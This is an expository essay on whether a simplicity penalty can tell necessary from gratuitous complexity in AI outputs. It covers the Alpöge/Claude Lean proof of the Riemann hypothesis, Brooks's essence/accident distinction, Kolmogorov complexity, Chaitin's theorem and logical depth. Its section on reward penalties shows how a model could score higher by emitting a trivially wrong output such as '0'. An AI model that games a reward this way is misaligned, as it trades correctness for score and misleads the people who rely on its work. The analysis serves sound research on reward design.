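# Can a simplicity penalty separate necessary from gratuitous complexity in AI outputs?

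## What counts as necessary or gratuitous complexity

AI systems now write proofs, programs and plans that work but that the people relying on them cannot follow. Every correct answer to the problem may be long and intricate, or a much simpler answer may exist and the system wrote a convoluted one because nothing in its training discouraged it. Readers usually cannot tell which is the case, so they do not know whether to keep studying the answer or ask for a simpler one.

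One proposed remedy is a *simplicity penalty*, a term in training or selection that lowers an output's score as its measured complexity rises. An *output* is what a model gives people to use or check, as distinct from the *reasoning trace*, the text it writes while working towards the output. The penalty is meant to remove only the complexity a problem does not require, which presupposes some account of what the problem does require.

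The largest recent case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called a kernel checks every step of a proof. A day after its release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but none of them could explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

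Alpöge suspected that he and Claude had made the proof longer than it needed to be. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", he wrote, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines of code and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks. It took this second proof to establish that more than 99 percent of the original lines were unnecessary.

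### Essence and accident

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay on why software stays hard to build, is a standard source in software engineering for the distinction between complexity that belongs to a problem and complexity that comes from how the problem is handled. Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into essence and accident, terms he took from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in the nature of software, while accidental ones accompany its production today but are not inherent. For Brooks, the essence of a program is a construct of interlocking concepts, made up of data, algorithms and the relations between them, that stays the same however a programmer represents it.

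Brooks's clearest example of accidental complexity is machine code. A program written in it deals with bits, registers and branches, none of which are part of the job it does for its user. A high-level language hides these details, which removes a whole level of complexity that isn't inherent to the program. Brooks reports that most observers credited such languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

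Brooks used the distinction to argue that removing accidental difficulties can raise productivity only so much. If they take up a fraction *a* of all effort, removing every one of them multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that accidental difficulties still took up that much of the effort in the software of his day. The Riemann proof shrank by a factor of roughly 200, which by the same arithmetic makes the accidental share about 99.5 percent, although this counts lines of code rather than effort. Machine-written work may contain far more accidental complexity than the human-written programs Brooks had in mind.

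Brooks also counted some arbitrary complexity as essential. He wrote that much of what a programmer must master is arbitrary, because the program has to fit interfaces and institutions that different people designed at different times. A payroll program, for example, has to reproduce every exception in the tax code, and even if the exceptions are silly, no redesign of the software alone will remove them. So "necessary" can only mean that nobody could do the job as specified with less complexity, whether or not that complexity is elegant or profound.

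### A definition

That reading is easy to make exact. Take a task *x*. The *acceptance test* is whatever decides that an output does its job: a proof checker, a test suite, a human judge. Let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs that pass it, and let *C* be a complexity measure, a rule that gives each output a number, such as its length in characters. The *necessary complexity* of the task is the lowest value of *C* that any passing output reaches:

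*N*(*x*) = min { *C*(*y*) : *y* ∈ *A*(*x*) }

The *gratuitous complexity* of a passing output *y* is the excess, *C*(*y*) − *N*(*x*). It is zero for the simplest passing outputs and positive for all other passing outputs. It is undefined for an output that fails the test, because that output does not do the job.

Under this definition, *N*(*x*) is a property of the task for a given measure and test, and the gratuitous part of an output is an amount of complexity, not a particular set of lines. An editor cannot in general remove it by deleting lines, because the simplest correct output may share no line with the one being edited. In this respect the definition differs from that of Brooks, who spoke as though one could go through a program and sort its difficulties into two groups.

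### Three programs that recognise primes

One example is the task of deciding whether a whole number *n* from 2 to 1000 is prime, meaning it has no divisors other than 1 and itself. The three Python programs below do this correctly for all 999 inputs.

| Program | Method | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| (a) `n in {2,3,5,7,11,…,997}`, with all the primes written out | Table | about 640 |
| (b) `all(n%d for d in range(2,n))` | Trial division | 28 |
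| (c) `-~factorial(n-1)%n<1` | Wilson's theorem | 20, if `factorial` is already imported |

Program (a) lists the 168 primes below 1000 and looks up *n* in the list. It contains no mathematics, and a reader can check it against any printed table of primes, but the list doesn't show what the numbers have in common.

Program (b) follows the definition of a prime. `n%d` is the remainder when *n* is divided by *d*, and `range(2,n)` runs through every whole number from 2 to *n* − 1. Python treats a remainder of zero as false and any other as true, so `all(...)` is true exactly when no number in the range divides *n* evenly. For *n* = 9, the program gets remainder 1 with 2, then remainder 0 with 3, and stops with the answer "false".

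Program (c) uses Wilson's theorem, which states that a whole number *n* greater than 1 is prime exactly when *n* divides (*n* − 1)! + 1. The factorial (*n* − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. For 7, the sum is 720 + 1 = 721, which is 7 × 103. For 9, it is 40,321, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9. In the code, the prefix `-~` adds 1, and `%n<1` tests whether the remainder is zero.

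The theorem itself has a short proof. If *n* is composite, it has a divisor *d* between 2 and *n* − 1. Since *d* is a factor of (*n* − 1)!, it cannot divide (*n* − 1)! + 1, so neither can *n*. If *n* is prime, every number from 1 to *n* − 1 has a partner in the same range such that their product is 1 more than a multiple of *n*. Only 1 and *n* − 1 are their own partners. The other numbers cancel in pairs, so (*n* − 1)! is *n* − 1 more than a multiple of *n*, and adding 1 gives a multiple of *n*.

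The shortest of the three programs is the hardest to understand. A reader who doesn't know Wilson's theorem could take a long time to see what its 20 characters have to do with primes. The program is also very inefficient. To decide that 997 is prime, it computes 996!, which has 2,556 digits.

### What the answer depends on

If *C* counts characters, trial division has at least 8 gratuitous ones and the table has at least 620. Those figures depend on the choice of *C*. If *C* counted arithmetic operations for the worst input, the table would score better because it needs only a single lookup, while trial division takes 995 remainders to check 997. If *C* measured how much a reader has to know already, trial division would arguably be the simplest, since it is little more than the definition of a prime written in Python. The readable edition of the Riemann proof raises the same difficulty.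 It is about 224,000 lines longer than the compact edition, and all of those lines are gratuitous if *C* counts lines of code, even though the edition was meant to help people read the proof.

Whether complexity in code is necessary can depend on what the team expects to change. In *Why LLMs can't make your code simpler*, Alvarez Vecino (2026) gives an invented example of a program that sends requests to models from two companies. One version has a separate class, or self-contained unit of code, for each company, and both classes repeat the same lines for preparing messages and retrying failed calls. Merging the classes makes the code shorter and improves its scores on the usual software metrics. But if the team expects to drop one of the companies next month, he prefers the separate version, because someone can then remove that company's code by deleting a file. Counting lines or branches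 can't account for that expectation, because only the team knows about it.

The acceptance test matters as much as the measure. Adding *n* = 1 to the prime task makes both short programs fail, because they classify 1 as prime, while the table still works. Relaxing the test allows much shorter programs. For example, `2**n%n==2` has nine characters and is wrong only for 2, 341, 561 and 645, so it would pass a test suite that omitted those four numbers. In general, a stricter test shrinks *A*(*x*), and the minimum over a smaller set can stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall.

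People who write requirements therefore determine how much complexity is necessary, often without noticing. Alvarez Vecino describes how his company, Answer.AI, replaced Stripe's subscription service with a simpler scheme in which customers save a card and the company charges it on request or whenever their credit runs low. The payment code was roughly 300 lines. After launch, the team discovered that Indian cards do not permit the automatic charges. When he asked a language model for a solution, it proposed returning to subscriptions, which do work in India, or supporting both systems. The team instead let Indian customers add credit manually. If automatic payment in India is a requirement, the 300-line system fails to meet it and the extra code is necessary; otherwise the extra code is gratuitous. The model's proposal would have been reasonable under that requirement, but the team decided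 it did not need automatic payment in India.

For proofs, people can disagree even about whether there is an output to measure. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that test, the 17-million-line original is not a proof, so it lies outside *A*(*x*) no matter how many kernels accept it.

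Even with the measure and the test settled, someone still has to find the minimum. A correct output proves only that *N*(*x*) is no higher than that output's complexity. Program (c), for example, can lose its leading minus sign, even though it looks as short as possible. Removing the sign negates the sum, but *n* divides a number exactly when it divides its negative. The program is then 19 characters long, which raises every figure for gratuitous length by one. Proving that 19 is the minimum would require ruling out every shorter string, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ strings of 18 printable characters alone. No general procedure can compute *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given output.

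The Riemann proof shows that failing to find a shorter version does not mean none exists. Volunteers first tried automatically removing dead code, the lines that the final theorem does not depend on. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that this could cut at most about 8 percent. Nearly every line was in use, so a careful engineer might have concluded that nearly every line was needed. Further trimming by the Lean community brought the total down by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines, before the rewritten proof replaced it. According to Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition by 27 November, but it still stood at about 480,000 lines, counting comments. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter proof of his own,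 thought this was a local minimum, where no small change helps but a large one might. He may be right, since progress had also stalled on the earlier version before a rewrite made the proof far shorter.

### Three ways to apply the pressure

Developers can train a model to produce simpler outputs, choose the simpler ones among finished outputs, or rewrite outputs to simplify them. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines a different question, which is whether training favours simple weights or simple goals.

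A penalty in the reward changes the model itself. In the simplest form, the reward for an output *y* is *p*(*y*) − λ*C*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is 1 if *y* passes the acceptance test and 0 if it fails, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Alvarez Vecino once expected AI companies to fix overcomplicated code this way, with *C* as the number of lines or the number of independent paths through a program. The scheme is attractive because the trainer does not need to know *N*(*x*). *N*(*x*) is constant for any one task, so ranking the correct outputs by total complexity also ranks them by gratuitous complexity.

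The penalty can rank a short incorrect output above a long correct one. Let *C* be length in characters and λ be 1/100. Wilson's program in its 20-character form scores 0.80, trial division scores 0.72, and the table scores about −5.4. The one-character program `0`, which labels every number composite, scores −0.01. A model that could produce only the table would therefore score higher by printing `0`, and so would every model on any task whose necessary complexity exceeded 101 characters. The penalty is the same for necessary and gratuitous characters, so it first harms performance on tasks that need long answers. A trainer can prevent this failure by capping the penalty below the reward for passing, but then shortening an output that stays beyond the cap doesn't raise its reward.

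A developer can avoid trading correctness for simplicity by drawing several finished outputs from the model, discarding those that fail the test and keeping the simplest of the rest. A short wrong answer can then be chosen only if it passes the test. This takes extra compute, since most of the outputs are discarded, and it can't yield a better kind of solution if the model writes the same kind every time, such as a table of primes.

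Rewriting means starting from one correct output and looking for a simpler one that passes the same test. It suits cases where finding any answer is hard enough without also requiring a short one. Sernau's group used this approach, and mathematicians have long worked this way. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, uses the word canonicalization for the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The rewriter has to run the acceptance test again because a simplification can introduce errors. For the compact Riemann proof, the last of Rubinstein's checks alone took five hours.

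## Kolmogorov complexity and why necessity cannot be proved

Whether developers penalise, select or rewrite outputs, they can't tell how much surplus an output still contains without knowing the minimum, *N*(*x*). Mathematicians have studied this minimum since the 1960s for one simple family of tasks, in which the goal is to write a program that prints a given string of symbols. They found that for all but the smallest minima, nobody can prove that a program is as short as possible.

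### The shortest program

Fix a programming language whose programs are strings of bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *y* is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* and then halts:

*K*(*y*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *y* }

Here |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, and *U*(*p*) is what the computer prints when it runs *p*. If the task is to print *y*, the acceptance test is to run the program, and the measure is length in bits, then *K*(*y*) is exactly the necessary complexity of the task.

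The table of primes from the previous section has about 640 characters, or 5,120 bits at eight bits per character. But a line of Python of about 80 characters can print it, so the table's complexity in Python is at most about 650 bits.

The *conditional complexity* *K*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x* as input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, motivates it with the example of sending a text to a friend who already has a similar one, so a short message is enough. Conditional complexity often suits AI outputs better than *K*(*y*) because the reader of an answer usually has the question too.

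Both definitions ignore how long the program runs. Kolmogorov listed this as a disadvantage in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), the English version of his 1965 paper.

### How much the language matters

The value of *K*(*y*) depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *y*,

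|*K*<sub>A</sub>(*y*) − *K*<sub>B</sub>(*y*)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that runs programs written in another language. Putting a *B* interpreter written in *A* in front of the shortest *B* program for *y* gives an *A* program for *y*. This program is longer than the *B* program only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *y*. The same argument works with *A* and *B* swapped.

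These interpreters can be very small. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a minimal language he designed to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. He wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, which has eight commands, in 829 bits of a byte-based version of his language. Kolmogorov expected estimates from different reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which he considered precise enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*.

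An error of a few hundred bits is noticeable for a single page of text. Kolmogorov reported experiments in which people guessed how literary texts continued. These gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character for readers who knew the language and style. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters contains 2,700 to 4,200 bits.

For very short outputs, the constant can determine which one counts as simpler. Trial division and Wilson's program differ in length by only eight characters, or 64 bits. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that if one string is simpler than another on some universal machine, you can construct a different universal machine that reverses their order. So which of the two prime programs is simpler under *K* depends on the choice of language.

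### Most strings have no shorter description

There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than *c* bits shorter than the string. With *c* = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024. Almost every string is therefore *incompressible*, meaning no program for it is much shorter than the string itself.

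The outputs with the highest *K* for their length are random strings, which people rarely ask for. A typical string of a million bits looks like a million coin tosses, whereas a useful proof or program has regularities that allow a shorter description. For this reason, Shalizi objects in *Complexity Measures* (1999) that *K* is "really telling us what's random, not what's complicated".

### Penalising length and penalising *K*

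The difference between length and *K* matters for a simplicity penalty. Suppose a model writes a correct program with 20 functions and a licence notice, then adds 1,000 characters the task does not need. The table shows roughly how much three such additions would change each measure.

| Addition | Rise in length | Rise in *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate: copies of the licence notice above the functions | 8,000 bits | about 100 bits |
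| Random filler: a comment made of 1,000 random bytes | 8,000 bits | close to 8,000 bits |
| Needless layer: a wrapper around each function that only passes calls on to it | 8,000 bits | several hundred bits |

The boilerplate hardly raises *K*, because the notice is already in the program and a short instruction can copy it. In Tromp's language, printing any string twice takes at most 66 bits more than the string's length. Random filler can't be compressed this way, so a program that prints the output has to contain nearly all of the filler. Each wrapper uses the name of its own function, but one rule generates them all, so *K* rises only by about the length of that rule.

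A penalty on length gives the model the same reason to remove each of the three, while a penalty on *K* would remove the filler but leave most of the other two. Yet the wrappers may be what a developer most wants to remove, because anyone reading the program has to follow every call through them. A penalty on *K* would also be only slightly higher for the table of primes than for trial division, because the table's *K* is at most a few hundred bits higher even though it is more than 20 times as long.

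Penalising *K* has one advantage over penalising length. It would hardly discourage a model from restating a definition where the reader needs it or from spacing out dense code by a fixed rule, whereas a length penalty increases with every added character. But neither measure distinguishes helpful from unhelpful repetition.

### What the shortest program leaves out

A shortest program cannot contain much redundancy. Let *p* be a shortest program for *y*, and suppose a much shorter program *q* prints *p*. Then "run *q*, then run whatever it prints" is also a program for *y*. It is only a small constant longer than *q*, so it would be shorter than *p*, which is impossible. Therefore *p* is incompressible, up to that constant.

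Readers depend on redundancy. Russian has 33 letters, so a character could carry about five bits, but Kolmogorov's guessers needed no more than 1.4 bits per character. Over 70 percent of such a text is predictable to someone who knows the language, so a reader can spot a misprint or skip a word without losing the sense. A shortest program has almost no redundancy, because anything that follows from the rest could be left out to make a shorter one.

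Tromp submitted an interpreter for his language to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a competition for unreadable programs. He writes on the entry's page, IOCCC's *Most functional*, that the program celebrates "the close connection between obfuscation and conciseness".

### Why no program can compute *K*

We can approach *K*(*y*) from above by running all programs in parallel, giving each more time in every round, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed *y* and halted. Shen shows that the recorded length eventually reaches *K*(*y*). But we can't tell when it has, because some shorter programs will still be running, and one of them might yet print *y*.

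No method can compute *K* for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit routine could. A program could then go through all strings in order, use the routine to compute *K* for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Apart from the routine, this program needs only a short loop and the number 1,000,000, so it might be 11,000 bits long. But it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the routine were longer, a larger number would give the same contradiction, since writing a number down takes only as many bits as it has binary digits.

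The argument is a precise version of Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has fewer than twenty syllables, yet it seems to describe that number.

### Chaitin's theorem

No program can compute *K* for every string, and in the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematicians can almost never prove a lower bound on *K* even for a particular string.

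*Chaitin's theorem* limits what formal systems, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), can prove. If a formal system *T* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, and a program can list all its proofs, then there is a number *L*<sub>T</sub> such that, for every *L* ≥ *L*<sub>T</sub>, *T* contains no proof of "*K*(*s*) > *L*" for any string *s*. Yet for each such *L*, the statement is true of all but finitely many strings, because only finitely many programs have at most *L* bits.

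The proof follows the previous argument, with a search for proofs in place of the routine that computes *K*:

1. For a given *L*, write a program that lists the proofs of *T* one by one until it reaches a proof of "*K*(*s*) > *L*" for some *s*, and then prints that *s*.
2. This program's length is about *c* + 2 log₂ *L* bits. The constant *c* covers the axioms and rules of *T* and the search routine, and the second term is the cost of writing *L* so that the program can tell where the number ends.
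3. If *T* contains such a proof, the program halts and prints *s*, so *K*(*s*) is at most *c* + 2 log₂ *L*.
4. For large *L* this is less than *L*, so the statement that *T* proved is false.
5. A consistent *T* cannot prove a false statement of this kind. The program's run is a finite computation that *T* can verify step by step, so *T* would also contain a proof that *K*(*s*) ≤ *L*.

The threshold is low compared with the length of much machine-written work. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses 5,000 bits as an illustrative complexity for ZFC. If *c* were 5,000, the contradiction would begin at an *L* of about 5,025. Shen roughly estimates that the threshold is at most 100,000 bits (12,500 bytes) for most natural choices of system and language. The compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than that. If Shen's estimate holds for ZFC, nobody can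 prove from its axioms that the compact proof has no description shorter than 12,500 bytes.

Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, states the result in terms of necessity. He calls a program *elegant* if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. If a program of *N* bits can list all the theorems of a system, that system cannot prove the elegance of any program longer than *N* + *c* bits, where *c* is again a constant. Chaitin's earlier course *The Limits of Mathematics* puts the limit at *N* + 410 characters for a version of the programming language LISP. Every output has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many, but any one system can prove the elegance of only finitely many.

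Adding axioms can raise the threshold but never removes it. Chaitin interprets the threshold as a measure of how much information the axioms contain. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen disagrees, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives his main argument, that the threshold depends strongly on the choice of universal language. He seems right that the threshold is a poor measure of a theory's power. But the dispute doesn't affect the limit on proving necessity, since there is a finite threshold whichever language is chosen.

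The theorem rules out proof, but people can still be nearly certain that a string is complex. Shen gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses. By the counting argument, the chance that its complexity is 100,000 bits or less is below 1 in 2<sup>899,000</sup>, although ordinary set theory contains no proof that this particular string's complexity is higher than that. The same reasoning applies to random filler, but not to a proof or program that a model produced by searching for something that works. Such an output isn't a random draw, so the counting argument can't be used to estimate the chance that a shorter one exists.

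### Proving surplus and proving necessity

Finding one shorter output that passes the acceptance test proves that the extra length was gratuitous. For programs that print a given string, Chaitin's theorem shows that beyond the threshold it is impossible to prove that no shorter program exists. A failed search does not prove it either, because a shorter program may still have been running when the search stopped.

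This difficulty appears even for tiny programs. Tromp looked for the shortest program in his language whose output is longer than the program. He found a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, while the compression program gzip needs 344 bits for the same output. He calls his program only "a good candidate" for the shortest.

The minimum doesn't change when someone finds a shorter output. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the complexity of Feigenbaum's constant, a number from chaos theory, was low even before mathematicians knew how to compute it, just as a composite number was composite before anyone wrote it down. Likewise, most of the first Riemann proof was already gratuitous when it was released, five days before anyone could show that it was.

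Surplus is this easy to prove only with a measure people can count, such as characters or lines. Showing that one output's *K* exceeds another's by a given amount requires proving a lower bound on the larger *K*, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for large values. A trainer who penalised *K* therefore could not prove how much surplus an output contained, even with a much simpler output for comparison.

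### Where proofs of necessity exist

People can still prove that complexity is necessary in some settings, such as when the description language is too weak to express every algorithm. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. An automaton that checks whether the number of ones in a string is divisible by 3 needs exactly three states, one for each remainder the count so far can leave. No two remainders can share a state, because the same further symbols can bring the count to a multiple of 3 from one remainder but not from the other. *LT^2C^2* (2013) presents a language for describing sequences of zeros and ones in which Kolmogorov complexity is computable. However, a description that is minimal in such a language may be far from minimal in Python.

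Exhaustive search also works if there are finitely many candidates and every one can be settled. A Turing machine is a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. There are 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, Turing machines with four states and two symbols. In 1983 Allen Brady proved that, starting from a blank tape, those that halt do so within 107 steps and leave at most 13 ones. A two-symbol machine that starts from a blank tape and halts with 14 ones therefore needs at least five states. The hard part was proving that the remaining machines run forever. For five states the limit is 47,176,870 steps, which mathematicians proved only in 2024. No general formula can supply such limits, because they grow faster than any computable function.

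A time limit in the acceptance test removes the problem of programs that never halt. If a test gives every Python program ten seconds to classify the numbers from 2 to 1000, a computer could in principle try every string shorter than the 19-character version of Wilson's program and settle whether 19 is the minimum. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out this search, but at a billion strings per second, trying the 18-character strings alone would take about 10¹⁹ years. The same applies to the length of a Lean proof if the checker has a time limit.

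Mathematicians have proved that some theorems have no short proofs in certain weak logical systems. One such system, *resolution*, has a single rule: from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A* or *C*", infer "*B* or *C*". The pigeonhole principle states that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps needed to prove this principle by resolution grows exponentially with *n*. A model restricted to resolution would have to write an enormous proof of an obvious fact, and all the steps up to Haken's bound would be necessary. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the number of steps grows only polynomially with *n* if the proof may also introduce abbreviations for longer formulas.

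## Logical depth and the cost of finding a short answer

Even a trainer who could compute *K* would learn little from it about how much complexity a problem requires. In most tasks nobody knows the output beforehand, and any string that passes the acceptance test will do. If a program can always determine whether a string passes, then one procedure solves every solvable task *x* by testing all strings in order of length and printing the first that passes.

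The instructions are the same for every task. Given *x*, they take a constant number of bits, *c*, which covers the loop and the code of the test. If *y*₁ is the first string that passes, then

*K*(*y*₁|*x*) ≤ *c*

So if we measure necessary complexity by *K*(*y*|*x*), it is at most *c*, whether *x* asks for the sum of two numbers or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For the Riemann hypothesis, *y*₁ is the shortest proof that Lean accepts. Someone who already has the statement and the checker might need only a few hundred more bits to specify that proof.

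Running the search is infeasible because it has to test more than 10¹⁹⁵ shorter strings before it reaches a proof of 100 characters. *K* does not count this work, so it is very low even for the proofs that are hardest to find. According to Bédard's *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), Kolmogorov planned to study simple objects whose short programs finish only after a "thoroughly unreal duration", but published nothing more about them.

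### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure based on running time. The *logical depth* of a string *y* at significance *s* is the running time of the fastest program for *y* among those at most *s* bits longer than the shortest:

depth<sub>s</sub>(*y*) = min { time(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *y*, |*p*| ≤ *K*(*y*) + *s* }

*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives the definition in this form. As Bédard explains, the idea is that an object's shortest descriptions are the most plausible accounts of where it came from. If all of them take a long time to run, the object probably has a long history. The parameter *s* sets how implausible an account can be and still count. Coin tosses are 2ˢ times less likely to produce a program that is *s* bits longer than the shortest, so at *s* = 20 the definition excludes faster programs that are less than about a millionth as likely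 as the shortest.

A string is *shallow*, meaning it has little depth, if a near-shortest program prints it quickly. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it in about a million steps. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow. It is almost certainly incompressible, so "print this string" is among the near-shortest programs, and that program runs quickly. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) put the depth of a random string of *n* bits at the order of *n* log *n* steps. The table of primes below 1000 is shallow too, since the 80-character program that prints it finishes in a fraction of a second.

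A deep string can be produced by a short program that takes a long time to run, and no program of similar length produces it quickly. Bennett's example was an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the later positions.

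Depth also depends on what the reader already has. Let *n* be the product of two random primes of 1,000 bits each. Without *n*, the primes are shallow, because they are almost incompressible and a program can just print them. Given *n*, a few lines of trial division will find them, so their conditional complexity is at most a few hundred bits. But trial division could take around 10³⁰⁰ steps. At *s* = 500, the depth of the primes given *n* is the running time of the fastest factoring program that fits within the limit, and no known program that fits would finish in the lifetime of the universe. At *s* = 1,200, a program can contain one of the primes and divide *n* by it to get the other, so the depth falls to a fraction of a second.

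Raising the significance level *s* by a single bit can sharply reduce logical depth. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi proved that there is an infinite sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at certain significance levels, but is computable if each level rises by one. A figure for depth is therefore meaningless without its *s*. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that when running times are converted into program lengths, depth agrees with sophistication up to logarithmic terms. Sophistication is the size of the structural part of a near-shortest description.

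### The slow growth law

Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he called the *slow growth law*. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) applies the idea to nature and proposes that depth is what increases as life organises itself over geological time.

The simplest case of the law has a short proof, which uses a slightly different definition of depth. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi allow a program *p* for *y* if it is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest program that prints *p* itself, or |*p*| ≤ *K*(*p*) + *s*. Suppose a program *q* turns *x* into *y* in *t* steps.

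1. Let *p* be the fastest admissible program for *x*. It runs for depth<sub>s</sub>(*x*) steps.
2. "Run *p*, then run *q* on the result" is a program for *y*. Call it *r*. Apart from a small overhead, it takes depth<sub>s</sub>(*x*) + *t* steps.
3. Anyone who has *r* can read *p* off from it, so *K*(*r*) is at least *K*(*p*) minus a constant.
4. Since *r* is longer than *p* only by |*q*| and a constant, it is at most *s* + |*q*| + *c* bits longer than *K*(*r*).
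5. Therefore *r* is admissible at significance *s* + |*q*| + *c*, and the depth of *y* at that level is at most depth<sub>s</sub>(*x*) + *t*.

A short program that runs briefly can therefore add very little depth. Bennett's full theorem covers programs chosen by coin tosses, whose chance of producing an excessively deep output roughly halves with each additional bit of significance.

For a language model, *x* consists of the prompt and the weights, and *q* is the standard code that runs the model. The random numbers used in sampling add almost no depth, since random strings are shallow. So if a model writes a very deep proof in ten minutes, nearly all of that depth must already have been in its weights or its prompt. The time a model spends on an answer is a poor guide to the answer's depth, because most of the computation behind it may have happened during training.

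Depth inherits the main practical defect of *K*, since nobody can compute it in general. Researchers have looked for versions that are easier to handle. Doty and Moser, in *Feasible Depth*, define one for finite automata and one for programs that run in polynomial time, and prove that trivial and random sequences are shallow and a slow growth law holds in both. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, use a simpler measure in bits:

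depth<sup>t</sup>(*y*|*x*) = *K*<sup>t</sup>(*y*|*x*) − *K*(*y*|*x*)

Here *K*<sup>t</sup> is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* within a time limit *t*, so this depth is the extra length that the time limit requires. The proof of the slow growth law for this measure assumes that good pseudorandom generators exist. The law fails if fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem solvable in exponential time, which few researchers believe but nobody has ruled out.

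### Paying for time in bits

Leonid Levin's measure, *Kt*, combines program length and running time in one number:

*Kt*(*y*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ *t* : *p* prints *y* within *t* steps }

Doubling the running time adds one bit to the penalty, the same as making the program one bit longer. This weighting matches the time needed to search for a program. There are 2ᵏ programs of *k* bits, so trying each of them for *t* steps takes 2ᵏ × *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is *k* + log₂ *t*.

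Under *Kt*, an answer no longer scores low just because exhaustive search can find it. If the shortest proof of a theorem is 10,000 bits long, the search may have to test about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the logarithm of its running time alone then adds about 10,000 to the score. Printing the proof directly scores about 10,013, plus a constant. Blind search therefore scores about the same as writing the proof out, and only a better method can lower the score.

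Unlike *K*, *Kt* is computable. Printing *y* directly sets an upper limit on *Kt*(*y*), and any program that beats this limit must halt within a known time. A computer can therefore find *Kt*(*y*) by trying all the candidates, which takes exponential time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists proving that no polynomial-time method exists as a long-standing open problem.

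Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, applies *Kt* to proofs in a way that fits the definition of necessary complexity exactly. For a true formula τ of propositional logic and a proof system *P*, he takes the lowest value of *Kt*(*w*|τ) over all *P*-proofs *w* of τ. Call this minimum *i*. If a search algorithm *A* finds a proof of τ in *t* steps, then *A* is itself a program that prints a proof given τ, so

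*i* ≤ |*A*| + log₂ *t*

The algorithm therefore needs at least 2<sup>*i* − |*A*|</sup> steps. Krajíček also describes an algorithm that finds a proof in at most 2<sup>O(*i*)</sup> steps by trying all combinations of program and time limit, in increasing order of program length plus the logarithm of the time limit. For a fixed search algorithm, *i* is thus roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find a proof.

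This is an attractive definition of how hard a theorem is, but it barely constrains a large AI model. If *A* includes trillions of bits of weights, |*A*| will exceed *i* for any formula whose proof is shorter than that. The lower bound on search time is then less than one step, because the weights might already contain the proof.

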